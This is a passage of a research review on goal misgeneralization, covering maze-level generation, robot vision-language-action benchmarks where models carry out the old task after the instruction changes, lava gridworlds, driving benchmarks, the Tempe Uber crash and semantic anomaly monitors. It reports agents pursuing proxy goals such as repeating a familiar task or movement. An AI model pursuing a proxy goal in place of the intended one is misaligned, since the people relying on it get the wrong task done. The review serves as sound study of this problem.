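Mead and colleagues measured whether agents could solve difficult mazes, not whether they pursued a proxy goal. To avoid unsolvable mazes, their estimate gives a score of zero to any maze the agent has never solved, which could make a proxy goal harder to correct. A mouse that always goes to the corner might never solve a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and the program would then discard the maze that could correct it.

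*PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does not estimate regret. It scores a level by how much a trial update on it changes the policy's weights, on the grounds that a larger change means more learning. Its agents scored 96.4% on unfamiliar mazes, compared with 80.8% for the best rival. However, the minimax theorem does not cover this method, because a level can change the weights a lot even if the agent's regret on it is low.

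### Reachable levels and correct rewards

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state two assumptions behind the case for minimax regret, one of which is that distinguishing levels are available for training once the adversary has identified them. They argue that simulators and learned world models can already provide a very wide range of situations. The adversary does not need to know the proxy goal, but it can choose only from levels that its generator or editor can produce.

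The other assumption is that the reward is correct in those levels. A designer who has only ever seen cheese in the corner might write a reward for reaching the corner. Moving the cheese would then reinforce the mistake, because the adversary would measure regret against the wrong goal. Designers are also most likely to overlook something in unusual situations, so the levels that matter most to this method may have the least reliable rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in rare levels. For cases where no distinguishing level is available before deployment, they point to other approaches, such as having the agent ask an expert for help.

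## Robot arms facing new tables, new objects and changed instructions

The minimax regret experiments used grid mazes in which the goal could move but there was no scenery to vary. In robot manipulation, both the goal and the scenery can change, and several recent benchmarks vary them separately. Robots controlled by pretrained vision-language-action models often keep working on an unfamiliar tabletop, and some can pick up objects that were absent from their robot training. But when researchers kept the scene and changed the instruction, the models they tested nearly always carried on with the old task. No experiment has isolated whether varying the scenery in training helps robots handle new objects, and the successes so far seem to come more from pretraining and practice with varied objects.

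### Large models that mostly learn by imitation

OpenVLA appears in several of these studies and is fairly typical. It combines two image encoders with Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. At each step it receives a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a small movement of the gripper as a set of numbers, each with 256 possible values. Its developers first trained it on more than 970,000 recorded robot trajectories. Other researchers then *fine-tune* it (train it further) on their own robot and tasks.

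The game agents in earlier sections were far smaller and learned about coins and cheese only from their training levels. A VLA may already be able to recognize a mug before it first handles one. If it then picks up a mug correctly, the reason could be its pretraining rather than anything the designer randomized.

VLAs also often learn by imitation, so a small error can take the robot to a position that no demonstration covered, where it is likely to make a larger error. A robot may therefore recognise a new object correctly and still fail because its grip slipped once.

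### Sixteen tables and sixteen objects

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, fine-tuned OpenVLA in a simulator to pick up an object and put it on a plate. One version imitated about 16,000 demonstrations from a motion-planning program. The other trained briefly on 140 demonstrations and then learned by trial and error using PPO, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1 for placing it.

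Both versions were trained on the same kind of randomized scene. Each episode used one of 16 tabletops and one of 16 objects, and the simulator placed the object and a yellow plate at random within a rectangle. The tests introduced five new tabletops, nine new objects and 16 new receptacles, along with strange textures, reworded instructions and changed positions. The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs.

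| Kind of test | Change | Imitation | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| Vision | New tabletop | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Vision | Faint texture over the objects and arm | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| Vision | Strong texture over the objects and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% |
| Vision | Strong texture over the whole image | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| Semantics | New object | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| Semantics | New receptacle | 61.5% | 75.0% |
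| Semantics | Reworded instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% |
| Semantics | Choice of two familiar objects | 61.5% | 75.0% |
| Semantics | Choice of two new objects | 29.7% | 57.8% |
| Semantics | Choice of two new receptacles | 45.8% | 59.9% |
| Execution | Object and plate outside the usual area | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| Execution | New starting pose for the robot | 33.9% | 79.7% |
| Execution | Object moved during the task | 28.6% | 74.5% |

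PPO did better in every row, including the first, so the useful comparison is how much of its normal success each version lost. On a new tabletop, imitation lost 8% and PPO lost 10%. With a new object, imitation lost 42% and PPO lost 24%. When the object moved during the task, imitation lost 63% and PPO lost 21%.

The two versions had practised on the same 16 tabletops, so visual variety cannot explain why one performed so much better with new objects. Liu and colleagues suspect that neither training method adds visual robustness beyond what the randomized tabletops provide. They say PPO learned, through trial and error, a way of grasping that depends less on the type of object.

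We also can't tell how much the varied tabletops helped either version with new objects, because the objects varied in training too. A policy that has lifted 16 different objects has practised the skill it needs to lift a new one. To measure the tabletops' contribution, the researchers would have needed to train a third version with the same 16 objects on a single table.

Most failures with new objects were failures of capability. The imitation policy grasped the new object 81.8% of the time but completed the task only 45.3% of the time. In one example, it kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding.

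### Choices that training never required

The tests with two objects provide some encouraging evidence of transfer. Every training scene had only one object and one plate, so a policy could have succeeded in training by pursuing the proxy goal of picking up whatever was on the table, regardless of the instruction.

If the policies had ignored which object the instruction named, they would have chosen the wrong one about half the time. With two familiar objects, this would have cut PPO's success rate from 93.8% to about 47% and imitation's from 78.1% to about 39%, but the actual rates were 75.0% and 61.5%. Both policies also did better than guessing would predict with two new objects and with two new receptacles, even though they had trained with only one receptacle, the yellow plate.

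So the instruction did influence the policies' choices. They probably learned to use instructions during pretraining, since nothing in fine-tuning required it.

Other work on reinforcement learning also suggests that fine-tuning partly brings out abilities a model already has. In *Many Ways to Succeed*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied π0 and π0.5, two VLAs from the company Physical Intelligence. Reinforcement learning raised π0's success rate in simulated manipulation from 41% to 75%. But the imitation-trained version could often do the same task too, though not reliably on the first try: when the researchers gave it up to 256 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once came much closer to that of the reinforcement-trained version.

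Li and colleagues then added a bonus for successful attempts that differed from the robot's other attempts. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, average success outside the training conditions rose from 48.1% to 53.4% for π0 and from 71.1% to 73.1% for π0.5. On a real two-armed robot, it rose from 64% to 75%. The improvement came from more varied movements, without any added variety in the scenery.

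### Seven changes to familiar tasks

LIBERO is a popular simulated benchmark with 40 evaluation tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Many VLAs succeed at more than 90% of them. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models after changing one aspect of each task at a time. The last column of the table shows the average drop in success across all ten models, several of which are variants of OpenVLA.

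| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | – |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 23 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 25 |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 30 |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 30 |
| Blur, fog and similar noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 40 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 60 |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 62 |

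Robustness to one visual nuisance is a poor guide even to robustness to another. Changes to backgrounds and lighting did relatively little harm to the better models, but moving the camera did more harm than any other change. Moving the camera is also a purely visual change, since the robot should still do the same thing to the same object. But unlike repainting a wall, it shifts every object in the image, so the robot has to work out again how positions in the image correspond to positions in the room.

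Some of the resistance to lighting changes came from the hardware. OpenVLA-OFT has a second camera on the robot's wrist, which sees the object from close up and is less affected by changes in the room. Under new lighting, it scored 85.8% with the wrist camera, and a version without it scored 68.2%. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time.

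The layout changes combined two tests. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene barely affected several models, but success fell sharply when the researchers moved the target object. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the target usually was rather than what it was.

### The instruction changes but the robot does the old task

Rewording the instructions had little effect, but Fei and colleagues doubted that this meant the models understood language well. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, it did almost as well as before on LIBERO's object-handling tasks but much worse on long tasks with several steps.

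The researchers then ran a *goal-replacement test*, which kept the scene the same but changed which object the robot was told to pick up. In one scene, the original instruction was to put the alphabet soup in the basket. When the new instruction named the butter, which was also on the table, the robot still put the soup in the basket. Success at the new tasks fell almost to zero across the models. In nearly all the attempts the researchers examined, the robot carried out the original task.

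This is a clear case of goal misgeneralization, in which the proxy goal was something like "do the usual task for this scene". In training, the arrangement of objects was enough to identify the task, so a model could copy every demonstration without using the instruction.

As with the coin in CoinRun, repainting the scene would not have separated the two goals. The training data would need to pair the same scene with different instructions. One group of LIBERO tasks does this by keeping the objects the same and varying the goal. Rewording the instruction hurt OpenVLA-OFT far more on those tasks, where its success rate fell to 53.2%, compared with 99.0% on the object-handling tasks. This suggests that the model used the instruction where training required it to, but depended on the exact wording.

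The policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment had also trained on scenes that revealed the task, yet they often chose the right object, possibly because the objects and plates appeared in new places each time and the policies could not succeed by repeating a fixed movement. A LIBERO scene looks nearly the same in every demonstration, so repeating a movement is an easy solution.

### Reaching for an object that is no longer there

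Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, found the same problem with other changes to LIBERO. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts at each task. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup and told the robot to pick up the salad dressing, it picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle had been. It also fetched the salad dressing when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

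These examples differ in their strength as evidence. A robot that receives gibberish has no better task, so fetching the usual object is not obviously a mistake. Grasping at empty air is stronger evidence, because the camera image showed that the object was gone. The goal-replacement test is stronger still, because the robot had a clear instruction it could physically follow.

In this benchmark, OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero success once the target had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4 units. On the tasks that share a scene, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time after position changes, and the other two models never did. Changing the colour, texture or size of objects, the wording of instructions or the surroundings generally reduced success less than changing positions did, though the effect varied between models.

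A fall to zero seems hard to reconcile with the scores of 70% or more for altered layouts in LIBERO-Plus. The LIBERO-Plus figure is probably higher partly because it also includes scenes with added clutter, which several models handled easily. How far an object moves also matters, since a gripper aimed at the old position may still catch it after a small shift.

Zhou and colleagues also asked a robot to combine two tasks it could already do separately, putting a bowl on the stove and turning the stove on. The robot consistently failed when given both in one instruction.

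### Training on the altered scenes

Fei and colleagues next fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 trajectories from scenes with changes to the camera, background, lighting, image noise, clutter and wording of instructions. The experiment is one of the closest available to a test of the report's main question, because most of the added variety was visual and two of the tests covered moved targets and new starting poses for the robot, which the training had left out.

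*MemoryVLA++* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three more models with and without the LIBERO-Plus training data. MemoryVLA stores information from earlier moments in a task, and MemoryVLA++ also predicts how the scene will develop. The table shows percentage success rates before and after the additional training.

| Model | Camera | Background | Wording | Object layout | Robot's starting pose |
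|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 55.6 → 92.8 | 91.0 → 93.9 | 81.0 → 85.8 | 68.7 → 77.6 | 21.7 → 30.3 |
| π0 | 13.8 → 79.6 | 81.4 → 86.2 | 58.8 → 72.5 | 68.9 → 69.4 | 6.0 → 21.1 |
| MemoryVLA | 42.7 → 91.4 | 95.0 → 95.3 | 84.4 → 79.4 | 84.7 → 75.7 | 44.9 → 48.6 |
| MemoryVLA++ | 36.4 → 96.8 | 90.6 → 97.0 | 88.7 → 71.0 | 83.8 → 78.6 | 68.9 → 49.7 |

Training with new camera positions greatly improved every model's scores on that type of change, but its effect on other types was inconsistent. Layout scores rose by 9 points for OpenVLA-OFT, hardly changed for π0 and fell for both versions of MemoryVLA. Three models scored higher with new starting poses, but MemoryVLA++ scored 19 points lower. Its overall average still rose from 73.1% to 82.7%, so the average alone doesn't show the losses.

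The way Fei and colleagues made the training data may help explain these losses. They replayed the movements from the original LIBERO demonstrations in the altered scenes and kept the attempts that succeeded, so the model trained on the same movements against more varied scenery. This helps teach the model to ignore the scenery, but it could also strengthen its tendency to repeat a fixed movement regardless of where the robot or the target is.

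Other explanations are possible. MemoryVLA++ trained for 60,000 steps both with and without the altered scenes, so adding them left fewer steps for the original ones. The layout scores are also hard to interpret, because the training included clutter and the test mixed clutter with moved targets. The wording scores of both MemoryVLA models fell even though the training data included reworded instructions. Neither research group repeated the goal-replacement test after this training, so it is unclear whether the models had started to follow a changed instruction.

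### A policy trained on chess pieces

Some robots handle new objects well without practising on a wide range of them. In *Action with Visual Primitives*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a real two-armed robot only to move Chinese chess pieces, flat discs that differ in the character printed on top, and then tested it on moving eight objects of other kinds. By contrast, the humanoid that opened doors in unfamiliar buildings met only kinds of door it had practised on.

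The AVP method builds on π0.5 but divides the work differently. A vision-language model predicts where the gripper should act next and marks that place in its internal representation of the image. A separate part of the network then produces the movement. The training labels come from the robot's records of where the gripper was each time it opened or closed, so nobody has to mark the images by hand.

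The researchers compared AVP with ordinary π0.5. In training, the robot had always moved pieces through a fixed point beside the board. The tests included this indirect route and a direct route new to the robot, on either the usual chessboard or a white cloth.

| Background | Route | π0.5 | AVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | Indirect, as in training | 7 of 8 objects | 8 of 8 objects |
| Chessboard | Direct | 0 of 8 objects | 8 of 8 objects |
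| White cloth | Indirect, as in training | 0 of 8 objects | 8 of 8 objects |
| White cloth | Direct | 0 of 8 objects | 7 of 8 objects |

The test used only eight objects, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. In the familiar setting, even ordinary π0.5 moved seven of the eight new objects, although neither method had trained with varied objects or deliberately varied scenery. This is good evidence that a pretrained policy can transfer a skill to new objects without domain randomization.

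With the white cloth, π0.5 went from succeeding on seven objects to none. A robot that fails when the tablecloth changes cannot use its ability to handle new objects, so visual robustness can be necessary for success in a new place even if it does not create that ability. AVP still worked with the cloth. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the marked target, which lets the part of the network that controls movement rely less on the appearance of the object and background.

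A robot arm could pick up and put down all of these objects much as it would a chess piece. An object that needed a different action, such as a full glass or a knife, would be a harder test of whether the robot understood what it was handling.

Shi and colleagues also report that real robots using their method lost little performance when they faced new objects and containers in two long tasks, as well as new lighting and backgrounds. The robots trained on 200 to 300 demonstrations per task.

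### Heavier objects

Two objects that look almost the same may call for different actions if their weights differ. People lift heavy objects more slowly than light ones. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, tested whether six VLAs do the same in 23 LIBERO tasks.

In 13 of the tasks, the container was closed and only the instruction revealed the change. For example, "the milk" became "the full carton of milk", and its simulated weight rose from 31.7 to 308.9 grams. In the other ten, the instruction stayed the same but the robot could see coffee or soup in an open mug or bowl. Xu recorded the first ten movement commands after the gripper closed and compared them using

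R = d(original, changed) / average of d(original, original) and d(changed, changed)

where d is the average difference between the commands in two attempts. An R of about 1 means that the robot's commands changed no more than they would between two attempts at the same task.

Most R values were close to 1, so the robots lifted heavy and light objects in about the same way. None of the three exceptions adapted sensibly to weight. SmolVLA, a small model, lifted more slowly when the instruction mentioned a full container (R = 1.38), but it also did so when the instruction mentioned an empty container (1.35) or was neutrally reworded (1.40). π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA lifted faster when the contents were visible.

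Many attempts still succeeded. When the contents were visible, π0.5's success rate fell from 90% to 77% and π0-FAST's from 93% to 74%. VLA-JEPA's fell by less than 10 percentage points whether the cue was in the instruction or the image. A high success rate with a changed object can therefore mean that the old movement happened to be good enough.

This is not necessarily a general limit on VLAs. LIBERO gives every object the same density, so its demonstrations gave the robot no training signal for noticing that a container was full. Xu likewise suggests that demonstrations record whether a task succeeded but provide little reason to vary the movement with the object. Training on containers of different weights might teach the robot to adapt, but training with different wallpaper would give it no information about weight.

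### Colour and shape on a real robot

In the mazes with yellow lines and gems, an agent's choice depended on which colour channels it had learned to use. A much larger model on a real robot also relied heavily on colour. In *WorldAug*, Kabir, He and colleagues (2026) used one robot to rearrange a table while another practised putting coloured blocks on a mat. The system turned eight human-authored demonstrations into 480 more by varying the target positions, lighting and clutter, and more than half of the new ones had other objects on the table.

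The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on the 480 demonstrations. It then succeeded 95.8% of the time when the target was alone in a random position, and 66.7% of the time with 11 other objects present. They also tested it with distractors that shared either the target's colour or its shape.

| Target position | Distractors | One distractor | Six distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly fixed | Same shape, different colour | 92.9% | 77.8% |
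| Nearly fixed | Same colour, different shape | 85.7% | 20.8% |
| Varied | Same shape, different colour | – | 72.2% |
| Varied | Same colour, different shape | – | 16.7% |

With six distractors, a robot choosing at random among the seven objects would pick the right one about 14% of the time, so the policy was barely better than chance when colour did not distinguish the target.

In training, a robot that went by colour alone would sometimes have disagreed with the demonstration, because the cluttered scenes could include up to three other blocks of the target's colour. But they could also include up to three blocks of the target's shape, and the policy learned to use colour much more than shape, even with varied light and clutter. Kabir and colleagues suggest collecting more scenes with distractors of the target's colour, which would address this specific confusion.

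All eight target objects appeared in training. These results show how a robot picks out a known object in a confusing scene, but not how it would treat a new one.

### Pretraining or randomization

Kabir and colleagues also trained MT-ACT, a smaller policy, from scratch on the same 480 demonstrations. It succeeded 45.8% of the time with the target alone and 29.2% with 11 distractors, less than half as often as π0.5 in both cases. Pretraining is a plausible reason for the gap, but the two networks also have different designs.

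The same study does not separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of more demonstrations. When the target appeared alone in varied positions, π0.5 succeeded 8.3% of the time after training on 16 manual demonstrations, 45.8% after 184 generated ones and 95.8% after all 480. The larger sets were also more varied, and Kabir and colleagues say that separating the two effects would require comparing sets of equal size.

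Much of what the seven VLAs in Xu's study represent about objects seems to come from images and text rather than from robot data. Xu compared them with the vision-language models they were built from, using *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a property such as weight or material from a network's internal activity. Robot training made 11 of 12 properties harder to predict from the activity at the words that named the object. In the part of the network that processes the image, the average change was tiny, although weight became somewhat easier to predict. But a property that a probe can predict may still have no influence on the robot's movements, as the lifting tests showed.

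Guo and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against randomization as the main explanation, since their robot moved new objects after training only on chess pieces. For Liu and colleagues' policies, the varied objects, positions and tabletops may each have contributed. An experiment that would settle this would fine-tune one copy of OpenVLA with 16 tabletops and one object, another with one tabletop and 16 objects, and a third with one of each, then test all three with the nine new objects on a familiar tabletop. This is feasible because Liu and colleagues' PPO training took about 42 hours on a single graphics processor.

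## Hazards absent from training

A car that misjudges an unfamiliar hazard can kill someone, whereas a robot arm that misjudges an unfamiliar object usually drops it. In simulators, agents that have learned to avoid a danger often fail when it moves or takes a new form. Driving models also handle harmless additions to a scene much better than blockages absent from their training. One study found that darkness impaired driving more than an unfamiliar animal did. Adding night drives to the training improved the agent's driving in cities but not around animals.

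### A lava lake that moved by one cell

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this kind called the lava world. The agent has to cross a lava lake on a bridge of safe floor to reach a goal. The bridge stays in the same place during training, but in the test it is one cell higher or lower. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

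Agents trained for a million steps with Rainbow and A2C, two standard algorithms of the time, averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points respectively in the test. Some agents ran straight at the lava and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode, both of which were capability failures.

The agents had encountered lava in training, and only its position changed in the test. Because they trained on a single layout, they could succeed there by learning a fixed series of moves. Leike and colleagues chose a single layout deliberately, because training on many would have made the test much easier. The agents received a grid of numbers rather than a picture, so their input had no visual appearance to randomize. Even in a version with pictures, randomizing the appearance would not have distinguished learning to avoid the lava from learning to repeat the moves, as with the coin in CoinRun.

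The average return also does not distinguish acceptable failures from catastrophic ones. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) counts the two separately in lava worlds shown as pixels, where running out of time is acceptable and stepping on lava is catastrophic.

A model can recognise lava and still move into it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models from 2025 a text version of the lava world without explaining the goal or the rules. The models' average scores ranged from −54.7 to −6.5 points, where the maximum was about 40. GPT-5-mini correctly identified the lava, but in one episode it wrongly concluded that it was level with the gap and moved up into the lava. Much smaller models learned the task through reinforcement learning in the lava world itself.

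### Roundabouts, hills and odd turns

In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained driving agents to imitate an automatic driver in one town of the CARLA driving simulator. Two earlier methods had succeeded almost every time in a second, similar town, but they succeeded only 8% and 20% of the time on roundabouts, which the training town lacked.

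Filos and colleagues trained several copies of a model to estimate how likely an expert would be to drive a given plan. If x is the scene, y a plan and q_k the estimate from copy k, their most cautious method chooses

y\* = argmax over y of min over k of log q_k(y | x)

The method scores each plan by the lowest rating it gets from any copy of the model, then chooses the plan with the highest score. This raised success on roundabouts to 42%. Disagreement between the copies also gave useful warning of a crash four seconds ahead, and a later version of the method used it to trigger requests for expert help.

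These tests changed the road's shape but added no hazards, and 42% is still a poor result. More recent benchmarks put unfamiliar things on the road.

### Unfamiliar obstacles

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but only one includes something the models did not encounter in training. The tests are *closed-loop*, meaning the car's actions affect what it encounters next. The table shows how much the four strongest models' scores fell, using a score that combines success with penalties for driving errors.

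| Change | Example | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless addition | Construction site in the next lane | Smallest of the four |
| New reason to slow or stop | Animal instead of a pedestrian | 7.2% |
| New obstacle to steer around | Unfamiliar object in the lane | 33.6% |
| New behaviour required | Waiting at a fully blocked road | 53.6% |

The models were good at ignoring irrelevant things, and many still braked for animals. They reacted more reliably to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, possibly because long legs look more human. But when the right response was unfamiliar, they usually kept driving as they had in training. All four crashed into a wall placed across the road. In most of those tests, the wall had a picture of a road printed on it. A rule-based program with access to the simulator's internal data succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, so the tests were solvable.

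Poor vision cannot explain all of these failures. One of the four models, PlanT 2.0, receives exact object positions from the simulator instead of images, so visual randomization could not have helped it. Yet its overall score fell by 25.0%, the largest drop of the four.

### Darkness, rain and animals

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) compared visual changes with a change in what was on the road. They trained driving policies in VISTA, a simulator based on recordings of real drives, then changed one condition at a time.

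| Change | Average fall in success |
|---|---|
| Countryside to city | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Dry weather to rain | 6.9% |

Darkness harmed performance three times as much as animals did, which is evidence against any general rule that new hazards are harder than new appearances. However, the test mostly measured basic steering, since a policy succeeded if it drove for 200 steps, or just under seven seconds, without the run ending early. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that replacing a car with an animal matters less for this kind of control because it changes the meaning of the scene more than its geometry.

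They also added night drives to the training of a policy that used features from a pretrained vision-language model. Its success rate in cities by day rose from 60.6% to 70.1%. With animals on a country road by day, the rate barely changed, from 97.3% to 96.2%, and with animals at night it fell from 86.2% to 80.8%. Each figure comes from about 100 episodes, so the falls could be due to chance, and 97.3% left little room for improvement. Still, these results give no sign that training on night drives helped the policy deal with animals.

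A better experiment would combine every hazard with every kind of weather. *WZPlanner* (2026) does this for roadworks, replaying 76 CARLA scenarios on a clear day, at foggy dusk and on a stormy night. Using this design with a hazard left out of training would separate the effect of weather from the effect of the hazard being new.

### Noticing a hazard without braking

Some driving models detect a hazard and still plan a path into it. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) edits real driving scenes to put a pedestrian or a stationary car in the vehicle's path, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow. It then compares the plans six models make with and without the object. This *open-loop* test scores a single four-second plan, so it misses any later reaction.

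When a standing pedestrian was two seconds ahead, seeing the pedestrian increased the share of safe plans by at most 2.1 percentage points for four of the models. The best result was a 35.7-point increase for Alpamayo 1.5 in scenes similar to its training data, but 62% of its plans there were still unsafe. This model writes out its reasoning before it plans. It usually mentioned the pedestrian and the need to slow down or stop, then planned to brake too little.

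*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) found a similar gap in CARLA. The planned path hit the hazard 58.1% of the time at familiar sites and 65.0% at sites with a new layout and appearance, so unfamiliar surroundings added little, if anything, to an already common failure. The failure was worse in a separate closed-loop test, even though the model could revise its plan as it approached the obstacle.

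Training on braking helped much more. Theodoridis and colleagues briefly trained one model, ReCogDrive, on edited scenes in which the correct plan was to stop before the object. They included as many scenes with the object beside the path, so that the model would not learn to brake at any sign of editing. The benefit of seeing a hazard rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points. For animals, which were absent from this training, it rose from 0.1 to 28.1 points.

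This is good evidence of transfer to a new kind of hazard. The researchers changed only the part of the network that produces the plan, so the vision part probably already detected that something was blocking the road. The model needed practice responding to the obstacle, which varied scenery alone would not have provided.

### Warning signs

Visual randomization might make an agent worse at noticing dangers marked only by a sign. If a training program pastes coloured rectangles onto road images without changing the correct action, the policy learns to ignore them. An unfamiliar warning sign is also a coloured patch, so the agent may drive past it without responding. Similarly, the jumping agents could no longer tell red obstacles from green ones.

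The risk that an agent learns to ignore warning signs depends on what the designer randomizes and whether signs matter in training. Varied lighting could help an agent recognise a familiar sign at dusk. Placing a real danger behind the sign in some training levels helps counter the risk, because an agent that ignores the sign then earns less reward.

Gerstenecker and colleagues found some related evidence when they covered parts of stop signs with snow, stickers and other textures. Three of the four strongest models were unaffected, but the fourth, SimLingo, committed stop-sign violations in 33% of scenarios, up from 6%. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line.

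When the main warning sign was removed from a construction site but the obstruction was left in place, the combined score of TransFuser++, which uses a camera and laser sensors, fell from 33.2 to 0. The model relied too much on the sign, or on its shape in the laser data, and too little on the blocked lane.

A designer could discourage this by adding and removing signs at random, whether or not the road is blocked. The model would then have to look for the obstruction itself. But it would also learn to ignore signs, which would be dangerous when the roadworks are hidden around a bend.

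None of these tests measures whether visual randomization makes agents miss warning signs. Testing this would require comparing two agents that differ only in whether appearance was randomized during training, in an environment where a sign warns of a danger not yet in view.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but that the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

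| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
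| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of the pedestrian's earlier positions, which would have shown that she was moving across the road. The NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer avoid the collision without braking harder than its design allowed. It then did not brake for one second, a delay Uber had built in because of concerns about false alarms. After that second, the collision was still unavoidable within the braking limits, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before impact.

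The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks contributed to the crash. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes.

The crash illustrates a hazard that was missing from the design. The car's sensors detected the woman, but its software had no suitable way to predict what she would do. The crash does not test visual randomization, because the car was not an agent trained by that method.

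### Monitors for scenes with an odd meaning

A separate monitor could watch for situations that the driving software misinterprets. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, define *semantic anomalies* as unusual or contextually invalid combinations of familiar visual elements. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) gives a real example in which a car's software correctly detected a stream of traffic lights, but the lights were switched off and being transported. Measures of visual unfamiliarity may miss such a scene because each part looks ordinary.

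Ronecker and colleagues' monitor uses a pretrained vision model to turn parts of each image into lists of numbers, then compares them with a database built from scenes where the car drives safely. A large difference triggers an alarm, and a filter suppresses some false alarms. In simulated scenes, the best version performed about as well as GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes another design, in which a vision-language model labels short stretches of video "Normal" or "Anomaly".

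An odd scene does not always require an unusual action, though. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks whether the car behaves appropriately. A vision-language model predicts the required action from video that stops before the outcome, and the monitor compares this prediction with the car's actual movement. The table shows the results on 235 generated video clips.

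| Monitor | Anomalies detected | False alarms on normal clips |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the video in one step | 53.6% | 7.2% |
| Predicts the action, then compares | 77.3% | 12.0% |

The two-step monitor caught more anomalies but also raised more false alarms. These rates imply that 110 of the 235 clips were anomalous, a far higher share than a car would meet on real roads. If only 100 of 100,000 clips were anomalous, then at the same rates the monitor would catch 77 of them and raise about 12,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 150 would be genuine. Braking hard at every alarm would itself be hazardous, but waiting to confirm each one, as Uber's software did for one second in Tempe, would leave the car less time to brake.

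## Agents given information about the goal that training did not supply

A monitor can flag an unusual scene, but an agent with a proxy goal also needs information about which goal to pursue. If the training levels reward two goals equally, that information has to come from elsewhere. Researchers have tried four ways of supplying it, and all four improved results in games or simple simulated worlds. But each relied on something a designer may not have, such as test levels or an exact list of the objects in view.

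| Remedy | Information added | Who supplies it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between candidate goals | Images from the new levels and one choice | A person | Access to the new levels and more training there |
| Asking for help | The right action at selected moments | An expert | The expert's time for as long as the agent is in use |
| Comparing runs | Which of two runs is better | A language model | 3,600 comparisons |
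| Redescribing the scene | Which familiar object a new one corresponds to | A language model, after a person states the new task | A language-model query before each action |

### Two candidate goals and one human choice

Armstrong and colleagues, whose standard CoinRun agent collected 59.13% of randomly placed coins, also tested a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). It requires images from the new levels but no rewards there. The procedure had five steps:

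1. The agent trained with the coin at the end of every level and recorded which situations earned a reward.
2. It explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, mostly moving right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps.
3. ACE produced two reward functions that fitted the training rewards but scored the new images differently. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end, and the other rewarded reaching the coin.
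4. A person compared a high-scoring image for each function and chose the one with the coin.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

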